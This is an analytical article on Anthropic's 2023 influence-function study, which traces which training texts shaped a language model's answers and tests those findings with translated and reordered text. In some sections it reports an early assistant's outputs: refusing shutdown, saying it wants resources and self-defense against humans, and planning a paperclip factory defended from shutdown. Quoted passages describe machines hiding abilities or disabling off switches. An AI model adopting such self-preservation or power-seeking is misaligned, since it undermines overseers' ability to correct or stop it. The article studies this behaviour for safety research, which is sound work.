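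On the most ambitious reading of the list, the story of the man dying in the desert is what Grosse and colleagues call a striking example of abstract generalization, in which an AI's refusal seems to draw on a human's instinct to survive. But the same top ten includes a quarrel over a truck and a geometry lesson, so a passage can evidently rank that high without any visible connection to the query. The desert story might also be unrelated and only look meaningful. People in danger are far more common in fiction than talking machines, so a chance match is more plausible for this story than for the four AI passages. The other survival passage adds little support because it shares the phrase "continue existing" with the query.

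The researchers used two methods to map which words in the desert story carried its influence. Their usual method credits each token with its own part of the passage's gradient, and it highlighted words like "he" and "well". The second estimates what would change if the model no longer had to predict a given token during training. It highlighted words including "monster", the man's word for the snake, and "anything to drink", which he does not have. This is what one would expect if danger and thirst mattered. The two maps disagree. The researchers think the second may be more informative, but they drew no firm conclusion about this passage from either.

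Seven of the largest model's ten passages are mostly dialogue, counting the chatbot script and the online thread. They include two passages with no apparent connection to the query, the talking shapes and the truck dispute. The query is also a dialogue, between a person and an assistant. The largest model's ranking might therefore favor text in which one speaker addresses another and gets an answer. That pattern would still be more abstract than a shared phrase, but it would have nothing to do with wanting to live, and it would not explain why so many of the speakers are machines.

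The paper's introduction makes the survival theme look stronger than the ranked list does. It describes the passages about Hal, the desert and a chronically ill person's quarreling body parts as all expressing a wish to stay, live or keep operating before a farewell, a death or a termination. It calls the body-parts passage "the third sequence", but that passage came from the word-matched search. The third passage in the unfiltered list is about geometric shapes.

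### Three other answers about AI

The same assistant gave other answers that sound as if they came from an AI system with views about itself. In the trade query, a person says the assistant has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness module proposes that it be allowed to be slightly harmful now in exchange for letting the harmlessness module be slightly unhelpful later. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that "encourages a race to the bottom" and says no AI system should make such a deal.

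For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a passage that scored 0.681, from a comment about parody and audiences who miss the joke. The commenter says that simplifying everything "sounds like a race to the bottom". The appendix's tables of readers' notes list the passage second at that size, behind a text on the Book of Revelation that scored 0.790. The researchers normally displayed the top passage that survived the sparsity filter, which may explain why they showed this one.

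The largest model's top passage, with a score of 0.126, explains safety problems in AI. It describes a cleaning robot that damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain, and later throws out an office plant because it has never seen one. The suggested remedies are to design the robot's objective with bad conditions in mind and to limit how much it may explore. Like the answer, the passage is about the general problem of keeping an AI system from doing harm while it pursues a task, and the two share some vocabulary that any text on this problem would use, such as "reward" and "harm". The researchers acknowledge that the passage contains nothing about modules that bargain with each other.

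The contrast is clear, though less clean than the labels "surface" and "thematic" suggest, because texts that share an idiom also share some meaning. The commenter on parody and the assistant both argue that a convenient concession would make matters worse, and both call the result a race to the bottom. Either the phrase or the argument could explain why the smaller model ranked the comment so highly. The phrase is the simpler explanation, and the rest of the comment, about busy people and misinformation, has little to do with the query.

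**Paperclips.** A person asks for a good plan to make a large number of paperclips and adds, "Let's think like a superintelligent goal-directed agent." The assistant proposes to acquire resources, build a huge automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut down production, and continue until resources run out. The request alludes to the paperclip maximizer, philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips, which it pursues at humanity's expense. Because the person asked the assistant to play a part, the answer is much weaker evidence than the shutdown refusal of how the assistant describes itself unprompted.

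The smallest model's top passage scored 0.910 and consists mostly of the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. It passed the sparsity filter because the repetition spreads its influence over many tokens. The other four of the top five are instructions for a server, notes on how search engines rank results, a student's list of musical compositions, and a request for advice on choosing between two men. None of these is connected to paperclips or AI. Grosse and colleagues note that the passages contain "paper", "such as" or the hyphen. The assistant's plan and the options in the request about the two men are both lists whose items begin with hyphens, so the surface overlap for the small model includes punctuation.

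For the largest model, the paper's main figure shows the fourth-ranked passage, which scored 0.075. It speculates that a self-aware machine might hide its abilities until it could protect itself from human intervention, then turns abruptly to climate change and gender inequality. The researchers printed the whole top five in an appendix:

- The highest-ranked passage is an essay about a computer game in which the player is an AI that converts the universe into paperclips.
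- Next is the part of Bostrom's paper on the simulation argument that deals with the odds that we live in a computer simulation.
- Third is an interview in which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce discuss a world without suffering.
- Fourth is the passage in the figure.
- The fifth explains why AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and power, using paperclips as an example.

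Only two of the five mention a paperclip-making AI, and only the fourth and fifth are directly about the dangers of powerful AI. The game essay discusses those dangers through fiction. According to the paper, the top passages for this query and the next were "almost entirely" articles about catastrophic risks from AI. In his talk, Grosse compared the top twenty to posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed such risks, and said that many discussed the paperclip maximizer.

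The two Bostrom passages are among the most interesting in the study because they are connected to the query by an author and a set of related ideas, rather than by shared wording or a shared situation. Neither mentions paperclips or describes an AI pursuing a dangerous goal. But people who write about paperclip maximizers also write about simulated worlds and the far future, often in the same places and in a similar style. A model could learn that these subjects go together without learning any argument that connects them. That association is more abstract than a shared run of hyphens, but weaker than an understanding of why a machine would defend its factory.

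In the query that the researchers call superintelligent, the person asks only "What are your goals?", without asking the assistant to play a part. The assistant answers that it wants to become super intelligent, gather as many resources as possible "in order to survive and thrive", and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents. According to Grosse and colleagues, this early version of the assistant talked like a misaligned AI in many situations, though it often added that the behavior was unrealistic or unethical.

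The passage shown for the smallest model scored 0.229 and comes from jumbled text about hacking servers for the video game Minecraft. One sentence gives the player's goal as collecting resources, staying alive and fending off both natural dangers and "other hostile players". The researchers treat this as an overlap in phrases, but the sentence also states a goal and says almost the same thing as the assistant's answer, in almost the same order. The passage may have ranked highly for the small model because its wording matched best, and that wording happened to carry a similar meaning.

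The passage for the largest model scored 0.088. It is an article about a hypothetical robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. According to the article, the robot will want to disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Survival, conflict with humans and superintelligence appear in both the article and the model's shutdown answer, as does the unusual spelling "super intelligent", with a space.

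For all three queries, the largest model's passages are clearly closer in subject to the answers than the smallest model's. Most of the largest model's passages are also expository. Those for the answers about goals and paperclips have people explaining what a dangerous AI would do, while those for the shutdown refusal feature characters in stories.

### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues describe a range of reasons an assistant might refuse to be shut down. At one end, the model stitches together pieces of training text without regard to their meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in great psychological detail, or works out a plan that would best achieve the character's aims. In between, it may have learned that certain kinds of characters behave in certain ways in certain situations, without understanding why.

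The researchers inferred that the model was imitating examples and descriptions of AI behavior at a high level of abstraction, an explanation in the middle of the range. They found no sentences in the training text nearly identical to the model's, even among the passages selected for matching words, which counts against the idea that it stitched its answers together from existing text. The influential passages for the largest model showed AI characters acting much as the assistant did, or explained how such systems would act.

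The researchers found weak evidence that the assistant's shutdown answer did not come from planning. If the assistant had resisted shutdown because it had worked out that it could not achieve some other aim once it was off, survival would be an instrumental subgoal, something wanted for the sake of something else. The researchers reasoned that one might then expect training passages about complex plans to rank highly, but they saw none. They say that they cannot rule planning out.

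"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" cautions that if the model had learned to plan, it might have done so from an enormous number of passages, each with too little influence to reach the top of the list. As an invented example, suppose that a thousand stories about AI each add 0.01 to the log probability of the refusal, and that a million passages of ordinary practical reasoning each add 0.0001. If the effects simply add up, the practical reasoning contributes 100 and the stories contribute 10, even though every passage in the top ten is a story about AI.

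Grosse and colleagues then appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than an explanation needs. Imitation fits the passages they found, so they see no need to assume sophisticated planning as well. This is a reasonable default, but the principle helps only in choosing between explanations that fit the evidence about equally well, and it cannot make up for a test that would have missed one of them. A model that did plan would also have to phrase its answer as an AI character would, and might well draw on the same stories for the wording. Hal's place at the top of the list is therefore weaker evidence against planning than it may first appear.

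The method makes planning even harder to detect. Influence functions capture only local changes, so the researchers expect them to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a computation. An ability to plan could easily depend on such circuits. The scores also leave out any planning ability that the assistant acquired in fine-tuning.

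Better evidence for imitation comes from a remark in Grosse's talk. He called the word "paper clips" tainted because the assistant did not respond this way when someone asked the same question about staplers. Resources, factories and protection from interference are as useful for making staplers as for making paperclips, so an agent that had reasoned its way to the plan should produce it in both cases. A model imitating its training text would behave as Grosse described if that text said a great deal about paperclip maximizers and nothing about stapler maximizers. He gave no figures and did not say how many times anyone had tried it. The comparison applies only to the paperclip answer, but it tests the explanation directly by changing the prompt and does not depend on the accuracy of any influence score.

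The wording of the shutdown refusal also fits imitation better than planning. The assistant says that it enjoys living and learning, as a sympathetic machine in a story might, and mentions no task that a shutdown would interrupt. The coffee robot in the article, by contrast, wants to stay on only because it can't get the coffee if it is shut down. This evidence is suggestive at most, since a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.

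The two explanations are also harder to tell apart for some answers than for others. The fifth paperclip passage and the article on the coffee robot explain, step by step, why a machine with an arbitrary goal would need resources and survival. A model could learn the conclusion from such a text and repeat it whenever paperclips come up. It could also learn the pattern of reasoning and apply it to new goals, and its imitation of a planner would then be hard to distinguish from planning. The stapler comparison suggests that the early assistant had learned only the conclusion, though a more capable model might have learned both.

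Anthropic has since developed the persona selection model, a broader account along the lines of imitation. It compares language models to actors or authors who can portray many characters, learned in pretraining from the real people, fictional characters and other figures in the text. The assistant is one such character. On this account, a list that mixes ship's computers with a man in a desert is unsurprising, because an AI character can be based on humans as well as machines. The ranked passages don't show whether the model treats any of this text as being about itself. In a companion piece, Anthropic wrote that being an AI currently "comes with some concerning baggage" and gave HAL 9000, the computer in the top-ranked passage, as one of its two examples. The company suggested that developers add more positive AI role models to the training data.

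## Ranked passages for ordinary questions and what hired readers saw in them

If larger models generally draw on more abstract text, the difference should also appear for answers unrelated to AI. The evidence Grosse and colleagues published is less uniform than Anthropic's statement that the trend is "evident throughout the examples we've studied". For arithmetic, computer code and parody, the smallest and largest models differ about as sharply as they do for the shutdown refusal. For simple facts the difference is small or absent, and in one case the smallest model's list of passages is the more relevant one.

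### Arithmetic, code and a joke

In the arithmetic example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out that she sold 72 altogether. The passage shown for the smallest model comes from a lawsuit over a fatal elevator accident, in which the parties dispute whether the clips that should have secured the car count as safety devices under a statute. It contains the word "clips" but no arithmetic. The passage shown for the largest model explains the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. The writer counts the friends of four girls, adds eight numbers to get 18, and divides by 8 to get 2.25.

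Neither the lawsuit passage nor the friendship passage ranked first in its list. The skipped passages above the lawsuit only repeat stray tokens, such as "add" and "rlca". A transcript of a math lesson ranked above the friendship passage, with a score of 0.083 against 0.081. In it, a teacher uses a tangent to find a distance and then works out the length of a scaled-down backpack.

Skipping these passages did not exaggerate the contrast. The lawsuit is at least coherent prose, unlike the passages above it. The math lesson is better evidence of a thematic relation than the friendship passage that replaced it, because the friendship passage repeats "friends", a word in both the question and the answer. The lesson shares little with the clips problem beyond a step-by-step calculation. Anthropic described the friendship passage as explaining the reasoning for "a similar problem", but this overstates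 the similarity, since averaging over a social network is a different task from halving a number and adding.

The code example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Programmers usually give the variables helpful names, such as "low" and "high". The researchers replaced these names with single letters to make it hard for a model to recognize the procedure by matching words. They then split the program into a prompt and a completion.

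For the smallest model, the paper shows a passage that repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest, it shows a binary search in Java, with variables called "left", "right" and "mid". The query is in Python, which has different punctuation and layout, but the two programs share a method and a few common keywords. This is one of the cleanest thematic matches in the study, but the researchers chose to show this passage, the third to survive the sparsity filter, "to highlight an interesting case". The two ranked above it were a Python program that reports test results and a Java routine that sorts a list. Neither is a search, though the sorting routine also works by repeatedly splitting a list. According to the researchers, the smallest model's top 100 also included real code, though it was less closely related to the query.

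In the parody example, a person claims to have a rare condition that makes true statements read as false, asks for false information to compensate, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant answers that it is Justin Bieber, who has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". The smallest model's passage (score 2.570) is by someone who remixed a Nickelback song to celebrate the band's Grammy nomination. The researchers acknowledge that it could be read as sarcastic, but its influence came mostly from the words it shares with the answer. The largest model's passage is a spoof in which the villages of a Scottish island become rival states after Brexit, and one of them negotiates "a peats-for-kimchi deal with North Korea". It mentions neither Canada nor Bieber, but the humor also comes from describing absurd policies in the language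 of a news bulletin.

For this query, the researchers also described the top 50 passages for the smallest and largest models, though they published only one for each. They wrote that all of the smallest model's top 50 contained keywords from the query, while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles, and parodies of public figures and cartoon characters. A pattern across 50 passages is much harder to attribute to a lucky choice of example, but it still depends on the researchers' own reading of passages they did not publish.

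### Simple facts and famous quotations

A model should complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The paper shows a passage from an economics text for the smallest model and jumbled study notes for the largest, and both state the answer almost word for word. For simple factual queries in general, the researchers found that the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. In a separate search of 100,000 passages on the smallest model, 36 of the top 50 for the inflation query contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index".

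Such cases provide little evidence for or against abstraction. A text can hardly teach that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation without naming both, so a passage on the right subject will also contain the right words. The same passage could therefore rank first whether the model relied on matching words or on the economic content.

Famous quotations are a more extreme case. The researchers used six to check that their method could detect memorization, including Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech and the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. At every model size tested, the top 100 passages all contained near-identical text. The largest model's top passage for Lincoln's speech is a web page that reproduces the speech and ends with a command to fear the Lord. For Tolstoy, it is a review of the novel *The Dinner* that begins with the same quotation.

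So the largest model also relies on surface overlap when the answer is a fixed string of words, and the size trend can only apply to answers that a model has to compose. The quotations also show that a relevant passage can get a low score. The review contains the whole Tolstoy sentence but scored only 0.009, while the page with Lincoln's speech scored 0.452. One likely reason is that the model already gave Tolstoy's short sentence a probability close to 1. A log probability cannot rise above zero, so even a perfect source could hardly have improved the prediction.

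### What the hired readers did

Grosse and colleagues hired readers through Surge AI, an annotation company, to get a fuller picture of the ranked passages. The readers covered the six most influential passages for each of seven queries in models with 810 million, 6.4 billion and 52 billion parameters, for a total of 126 query-passage pairs. Two passages appear on the lists of both smaller models, with identical notes, so 124 of the pairs are distinct. The readers did not cover the 22-billion-parameter model.

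For each pair, a reader briefly summarized the passage and described in about a sentence how it related to the query. The readers saw only the texts and brief instructions, so they presumably did not know which model had produced which list. But they gave no ratings, and the researchers did not mix in random passages to see how often a reader would find a connection by chance. The published tables have only one note per pair, so there is no way to check whether two readers would have agreed.

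The instructions also encouraged readers to find connections. They said that the passages came from a chatbot's training data and might have influenced how it processed the other text, and that some connections "might be subtle". Readers could answer that a passage was irrelevant, and sometimes did, but at other times they tried hard to avoid that answer. One reader connected an article about photography to a question about a bullet because photographers take "shots". Another suggested that a story about a slug that thinks it is a snail might be related to an answer about harmful AI because some shadows in the story behave harmfully.

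Some passages would have been hard for anyone to interpret. A 512-token passage can contain pieces of several unrelated documents, such as a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* followed by facts about Indian lakes. The readers did not see which words were influential, so they had to guess which piece mattered. They may also have lacked the expertise for some queries. One was unsure whether the binary search was "a binary sort or search". Another thought a passage solved the same problem as the query, although the passage's score matches that of the Java sorting routine.

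The seven queries shown to the hired readers did not include the shutdown, paperclip or superintelligence answers. The only one about AI was the trade query, in which the assistant rejects a bargain between its helpfulness and harmlessness modules. The published interpretations of the other three answers are therefore the researchers' own, and much of the study's reputation rests on them.

### How the lists compare

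Grosse and colleagues reported that the readers found a majority of the passages relevant, but gave no breakdown by model size. The table below gives a rough one based on the notes. It counts a passage as related if the notes show that it has the subject or kind of content listed for the query. An incidental shared word is not enough. Several judgments are close, and someone else might change many of the counts by one.

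| Query | What counts as related | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of a bullet without gravity or air | Physics of motion | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Who took the Ring to Mount Doom | *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| How people measure inflation | Rising prices | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| First US president | US presidents | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
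| A babysitter's wages | Worked calculations | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Binary search | Computer code | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Trade between modules | AI systems | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All seven | | 23 of 42 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The largest model has the most related passages overall, but the smallest has slightly more than the middle one. The largest model's lead over the smallest comes from the babysitter, code and trade queries. On the other four combined, the smallest model has one more related passage than the largest.

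The babysitter problem shows the clearest change from the smallest model, whose list has a passage about a German politician and five pieces of computer code. One reader could only suggest that the dollar signs in a piece of JavaScript were related to the dollars in the wage calculation, which may well be right. Four of the largest model's six passages contain math problems. The 6.4-billion-parameter model does at least as well, with calculations about medical tests, recipes and a video game. One of its passages calculates what college students pay per hour of teaching and uses that to estimate what professors earn, which is closer to the babysitter problem than anything on the largest model's list.

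The trade query also favors the largest model, though less decisively than the paper's main example suggests. The largest model's top six passages include the one about a cleaning robot, a text on misconceptions about making AI beneficial, an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer on the dangers of AI), an article on emissions trading, a confession by a professional internet troll and the story about the slug. The smallest model's third passage reports a fear that authoritarian governments will misuse AI, and according to the reader's note it involves a race to the bottom that only strict regulation can stop. The assistant's answer also uses the phrase "race to the bottom" and expresses much of the same concern. The paper instead shows a comment on parody for the smallest model, which makes that model look considerably less sophisticated than this passage would have.

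For the question about the first president, by contrast, the smallest model's top passages are more relevant than the largest model's. The smallest model's top passage is about George Washington, and the next two both identify him as the first president. The largest model's top passage speculates about the end of David Tennant's time as the lead in the television series *Doctor Who*. The only connection the hired reader could find was that the text describes an episode as "the first of a series of specials". The second passage is an article about the first Islamic institute of education, and only the fifth and sixth name Washington as the first president.

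This does not necessarily mean that the large model understands the presidency less well. The *Doctor Who* passage scored just 0.014, possibly for the same reason as the Tolstoy sentence. If the model already gives "George Washington" a probability of 98 percent, any text could add at most about 0.02 to the log probability. When so little can be added, small errors in the estimates could decide the order, which makes the top-ranked passage hard to interpret.

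For the bullet query, the two models have the same count of related passages, but the passages relate to the question differently. The smallest model's top passage is a real or imagined conversation with Stephen Hawking that repeats two sentences of the question word for word, and two others on its list are also about firing bullets. The largest model's list is mostly about general physics, including Galileo, Newton's laws and the use of quadratic equations. One passage explains that an object with no force acting on it keeps moving at constant velocity, which is the principle behind the answer. If both searches covered the Hawking conversation, the largest model ranked several general explanations above a text that repeats the question, which would fit the claim about abstraction well. The count doesn't reflect this difference because the readers' notes mostly record whether a passage is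 relevant, not how abstract it is.

The 6.4-billion-parameter model is the hardest to fit into a steady trend. Its list for the bullet question includes two texts about rowing machines that mention air or water resistance. Its list for inflation includes scientific reports about lava flows that inflate, and its list for Mount Doom includes two texts about sports that use names from Tolkien. These passages show surface overlap, even though the model has almost eight times as many parameters as the smallest one. Because the notes for the 22-billion-parameter model are missing, it is impossible to tell whether the improvement from 6.4 billion to 52 billion parameters is gradual.

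### The effect of the sparsity filter

The counts above include passages that the sparsity filter would remove, which are shaded gray in the readers' tables. The filter matters most for the smallest model. The passage displayed for that model ranks second in the readers' table for the trade query and fourth for binary search. For inflation, the displayed passage has a score of 0.122, below all six in the table. If the researchers followed their usual rule of showing the first passage to survive the filter, the filter removed at least 10 of the smallest model's 18 passages for these three queries. For the largest model, the same comparison implies that the filter removed only one passage ranked above those the researchers showed or said they had skipped.

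Filtering out passages does not always strengthen the case for a size trend. The smallest model's unfiltered list for inflation includes a collection of Pakistani headlines, a page of random comments and an article that compares the market to an LSD trip. According to the notes, only one of its six passages names the Consumer Price Index, while all six of the largest model's do. The filter replaces the smallest model's list with a clear textbook explanation, which makes its results look much more like the largest model's. So the claim that both models draw on equally informative text for simple facts depends partly on the filter.

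The effect is mixed for binary search. The passages ranked above the repeated letters are a Python program, a list of Airbnb destinations and a text about erectile dysfunction medication. The Python program is the only one of the six listed as code in the table above, so a reader who saw only the paper's main example would miss it.

### What a scored comparison would add

The Java search, the Brexit spoof and the math lesson show that the largest model's rankings sometimes favor passages that have little surface overlap with the query but an obvious thematic relation to it. So few examples cannot show how often this happens or how steadily it increases with model size. The 126 notes are also not 126 independent tests, because the six passages on each list all depend on the same query.

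Treating each query as one test gives a more realistic idea of the evidence. By the counts above, the largest model beats the smallest on four queries, loses on one and ties on two. If model size made no difference, so that each of the five untied queries were a coin toss, the largest model would win at least four about 19 percent of the time. This crude test ignores how large the differences are, and they are considerable for the babysitter and the code. It also leaves out the parody and the shutdown refusal, where the contrast is strong. But it shows that the readers' notes alone cannot support a general law about model size.

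The simplest improvement would be to have people grade passages from every model, mixed with random passages from the same training text, without knowing where each came from. The random passages would show how often a determined reader finds a link between any two texts. Graders would need separate scales for surface overlap and thematic relation, since the Hawking conversation would score high on both and the Brexit spoof on only one. The researchers would also have to choose the queries and the number of passages in advance, and have every passage graded, with and without the sparsity filter.

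*Under the Influence* describes a way to avoid judging relevance. The researchers chose a property in advance, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separated the training text that contained it from the rest. They trained one model on all the text and another without the selected text, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from that text. They then checked whether the influence scores picked it out. They also subtracted each passage's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. With "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", for instance, this cancels much of the influence of text that merely mentions boys or injuries. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the chosen property, and the results varied with the property, model scale and method.

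The same subtraction would help with the 2023 queries. Scoring "George Washington" against "John Adams" should lower the rank of texts that are only about something being first, and scoring a correct wage calculation against an incorrect one might separate texts that involve arithmetic from texts that only contain dollar signs. A fair comparison between model sizes would also need some answers that even the smallest model could have written. The smallest model's top-ranked passages are mostly irrelevant for worked arithmetic and code but mostly relevant for Mount Doom and the first president, which suggests that the size trend depends partly on how difficult the answer is for the model.

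## Tests with translated text, reordered text and separate layers

Passages on a ranked list differ in many ways. The scene with Hal contains a machine, a farewell, a dialogue and a spaceship, and a reader can only guess which of these put it at the top. An experiment can change one feature of a passage and score it again. If the passage keeps its influence when it no longer shares any words with the query, shared words were not the reason for its score.

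Testing an altered passage takes little compute because it needs only one new gradient, and the passage doesn't have to come from the training data. Grosse and colleagues recommend such experiments in their conclusion and ran them on translated and reordered text. They did not report edits to the stories that influenced the model's shutdown refusal. Replacing the computer Hal with a human navigator, for example, could have shown whether it mattered that the speaker was a machine.

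The tests score the original and altered text with the same formula, so they would not reveal an error that affects both equally. But they depend much less on how a reader interprets a passage.

### English passages and translated queries

The translation experiment used the shutdown query and a simpler one with the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen." For each of the four models, the researchers took the ten English passages with the most influence on each query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translated queries.

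In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence increased at 6.4 billion parameters and again at 22 billion, and was strongest at 52 billion. This is one of the few comparisons in the study with published results for all four sizes, so it is better evidence of a gradual trend than the ranked lists are.

Shared wording cannot explain the result for Korean, which has its own script. The largest model's most influential passage for the water query is about hydrogen-powered cars and includes the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". If that passage makes a Korean sentence about water more probable, the model must use some of the same parameters for both languages. Later studies have looked for such shared features directly. The Turkish test rules out shared wording slightly less well, because Turkish uses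 the Latin alphabet and its words for the two gases, "hidrojen" and "oksijen", resemble the English ones. The translated shutdown prompts also keep the English speaker labels "Human" and "Assistant", which might somewhat raise the influence of passages laid out as dialogue.

The shutdown result for the smallest model adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers tested each model on its own top ten passages. The smallest model's passages were influential mostly because they contained words like "existing", so translating them was almost certain to remove their influence. Other English passages, such as those on the largest model's list, might have kept more of their influence in translation, but the researchers did not report testing them on the smaller models.

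The water query is more informative. For simple facts, even the smallest model's most influential passages often contain the answer. If they did here, the smallest model was learning from English text that stated the fact, but that text did not help it with the same fact in Korean or Turkish.

A less interesting explanation is that the small model may barely know Korean or Turkish. In that case no English passage could help it much, and the experiment would partly measure how well each model had learned the two languages. Scoring Korean passages on the Korean queries would help distinguish these explanations. If Korean text about water had a strong influence and English text had none, the model would know the fact in both languages but store it separately. *How do languages influence each other?* (2023) made a broadly similar comparison for fine-tuning. According to *Examining Modularity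 in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023), that study measured what share of the most influential training examples for a test language came from each training language.

The 2023 experiment also lacked a comparison with unrelated Korean or Turkish text, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence depends on the subject of the query and how much would extend to any dialogue or encyclopedic sentence. Unlike the English version, the Turkish version of the refusal repeats the statement that the assistant enjoys living and learning, which gives the passages an extra sentence to influence.

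Grosse and colleagues published the results as colored squares, with darker shades for higher influence. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so to compare models, readers would need each passage's influence on the translation as a fraction of its influence on the English original, which they can't calculate from the shading. The experiment used only two queries, with ten passages per model for each, so it supports the direction of the trend but provides little evidence of its size.

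### Reversing the order of a fact

The word-order experiments began when the researchers noticed a pattern in the ranked passages for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", in which only the name counts as the completion. Influential passages mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. The largest model's top passages, which begin with the one about *Doctor Who*, fit this pattern only loosely, so a controlled test was worthwhile.

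The researchers wrote short training texts about two invented facts, which the models could not already know. In one, the prompt is "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion is "Zorald Pfaff". In the other, a substance called gleem is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium". They then altered the texts and measured the influence of each version. The table shows the pattern for Astrobia. The reversed sentence is from the paper, and the others are made up to illustrate each kind of change.

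| Change to the training text | Example | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, with the name still last | "Astrobia's first president was a man called Zorald Pfaff" | Stays high |
| Name removed | "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia gave a speech" | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | "The first King of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" | Lower |
| Unrelated text | "The bakery opens at seven" | Near zero |
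| Order reversed | "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower |
| Order reversed, office removed | "Zorald Pfaff was a keen gardener" | About the same as for the reversed sentence |

In the last two rows, the reversed sentence still has some influence, and that influence stays the same when the text no longer mentions the presidency. It must therefore come from the name alone, so it isn't evidence that the model has partly learned who was president.

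It is easy to see why a name would help. If each of its two words is one token, the log probability of the completion is a sum of two terms:

$$\log P(\text{Zorald Pfaff} \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(\text{Zorald} \mid \text{prompt}) + \log P(\text{Pfaff} \mid \text{prompt, Zorald})$$

Any text containing the full name teaches the model that "Pfaff" follows "Zorald", which raises the second term. To raise the first term, the model must learn to predict "Zorald" from the presidency, and only text that mentions the presidency before the name trains it to do that.

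The gleem texts showed the same pattern, and the researchers report similar results for real facts. Together these results rule out two simple accounts of what the model learns. If influence depended only on how many words a text shared with the query, reversing the sentence would make no difference, because all the words are still there. If the model learned the fact in a form it could use from either end, reversing the sentence would make little difference either. Bayes' rule shows what the second kind of learner would do:

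$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{office}) = \frac{P(\text{office} \mid \text{name})\, P(\text{name})}{P(\text{office})}$$

The reversed sentence trains the model to predict the office after the name. If a learner had consistent beliefs about who held which office, this should also make the name more likely given the office, as long as the overall probabilities of the name and the office stayed about the same. But a language model learns to predict text in each order separately, and its training doesn't force the two sets of predictions to agree.

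It is less certain how far the tolerance for new wording extends. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, ran a larger paraphrase test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They had another model reword 988 question-and-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data, then compared the gradient of each reworded pair with the gradients of five similarly worded original pairs, including the correct one. The correct original was the closest match 99.3 percent of the time. When they kept the reworded question but let the model write its own answer, the figure fell to 21.8 percent, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. This test used plain gradient similarity, without the curvature matrix, so it bears only indirectly on the 2023 scores.

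A different kind of test also suggests that wording still affects models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations of sentences and found that some were closer to those of sentences with similar words than to those of true paraphrases. These failures occurred in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

### Reversing a translation

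The order effect also appears in translation. In one query, the prompt is a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential passages have English text followed by a Mandarin translation. When the researchers put the Mandarin first in these passages, influence fell by at least a factor of ten, and some of what remained may have been noise.

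The only example printed in full is a passage about a singer and actress, in alternating lines of English and Mandarin. It scores 0.116 with each English line first and 0.030 with each Mandarin line first, a drop by a factor of about four, which is considerably less than the general description suggests. But the Mandarin text alone scores 0.020. Subtracting this suggests that the English adds roughly 0.096 when it comes first and 0.010 when it comes second.

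The passage and the query have unrelated subjects, a celebrity and a dog in a park, but both involve translating English into Mandarin, which makes them a good example of a thematic relation. Having the two languages side by side is not enough for this relation, since the flipped passage has that too.

### Why the order might matter

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the network's layers. A transformer builds increasingly abstract representations of the preceding words from the bottom layers upward, and its top layers determine the exact words to predict. In the original Astrobia sentence, the lower layers therefore represent the presidency and the upper layers produce the name. Reversing the sentence swaps these roles. The layers do not share parameters, so learning about the name in one set of layers does not directly change what the other set encodes about it.

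The researchers did not test this hypothesis. They also warn that their experiments concern influence functions rather than full training, which might change a model enough for it to learn to use facts in both directions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets its influence scores with the same caution. However, actual fine-tuning can produce a related failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A".

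The word-order results are consistent with the Korean ones because the English text about hydrogen cars and the Korean query both mention water first and its components second. Likewise, a story in which a threatened character pleads for more time has the same order as the shutdown query, where a threat precedes a plea. In each case the model learns what kind of continuation to expect after a certain kind of beginning. A large model can apply what it learned when the wording or language of both parts changes, but not when their order is reversed, even in a simple English sentence.

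This order effect may also matter for writing about AI. If an article names a fictional assistant and then describes how it deceives people, training on the article should make deception more likely when a prompt contains the assistant's name. The effect should be much weaker if the article describes the deception first and names the assistant only at the end. The 2023 study did not test this, and its invented facts were much simpler than a description of how someone behaves.

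### Where in the network the influence lies

Because EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, a passage's score is a sum with one term for each layer $\ell$:

$$I_f(z_m) \approx -\sum_{\ell} \nabla_\ell f^\top (G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\ell L(z_m)$$

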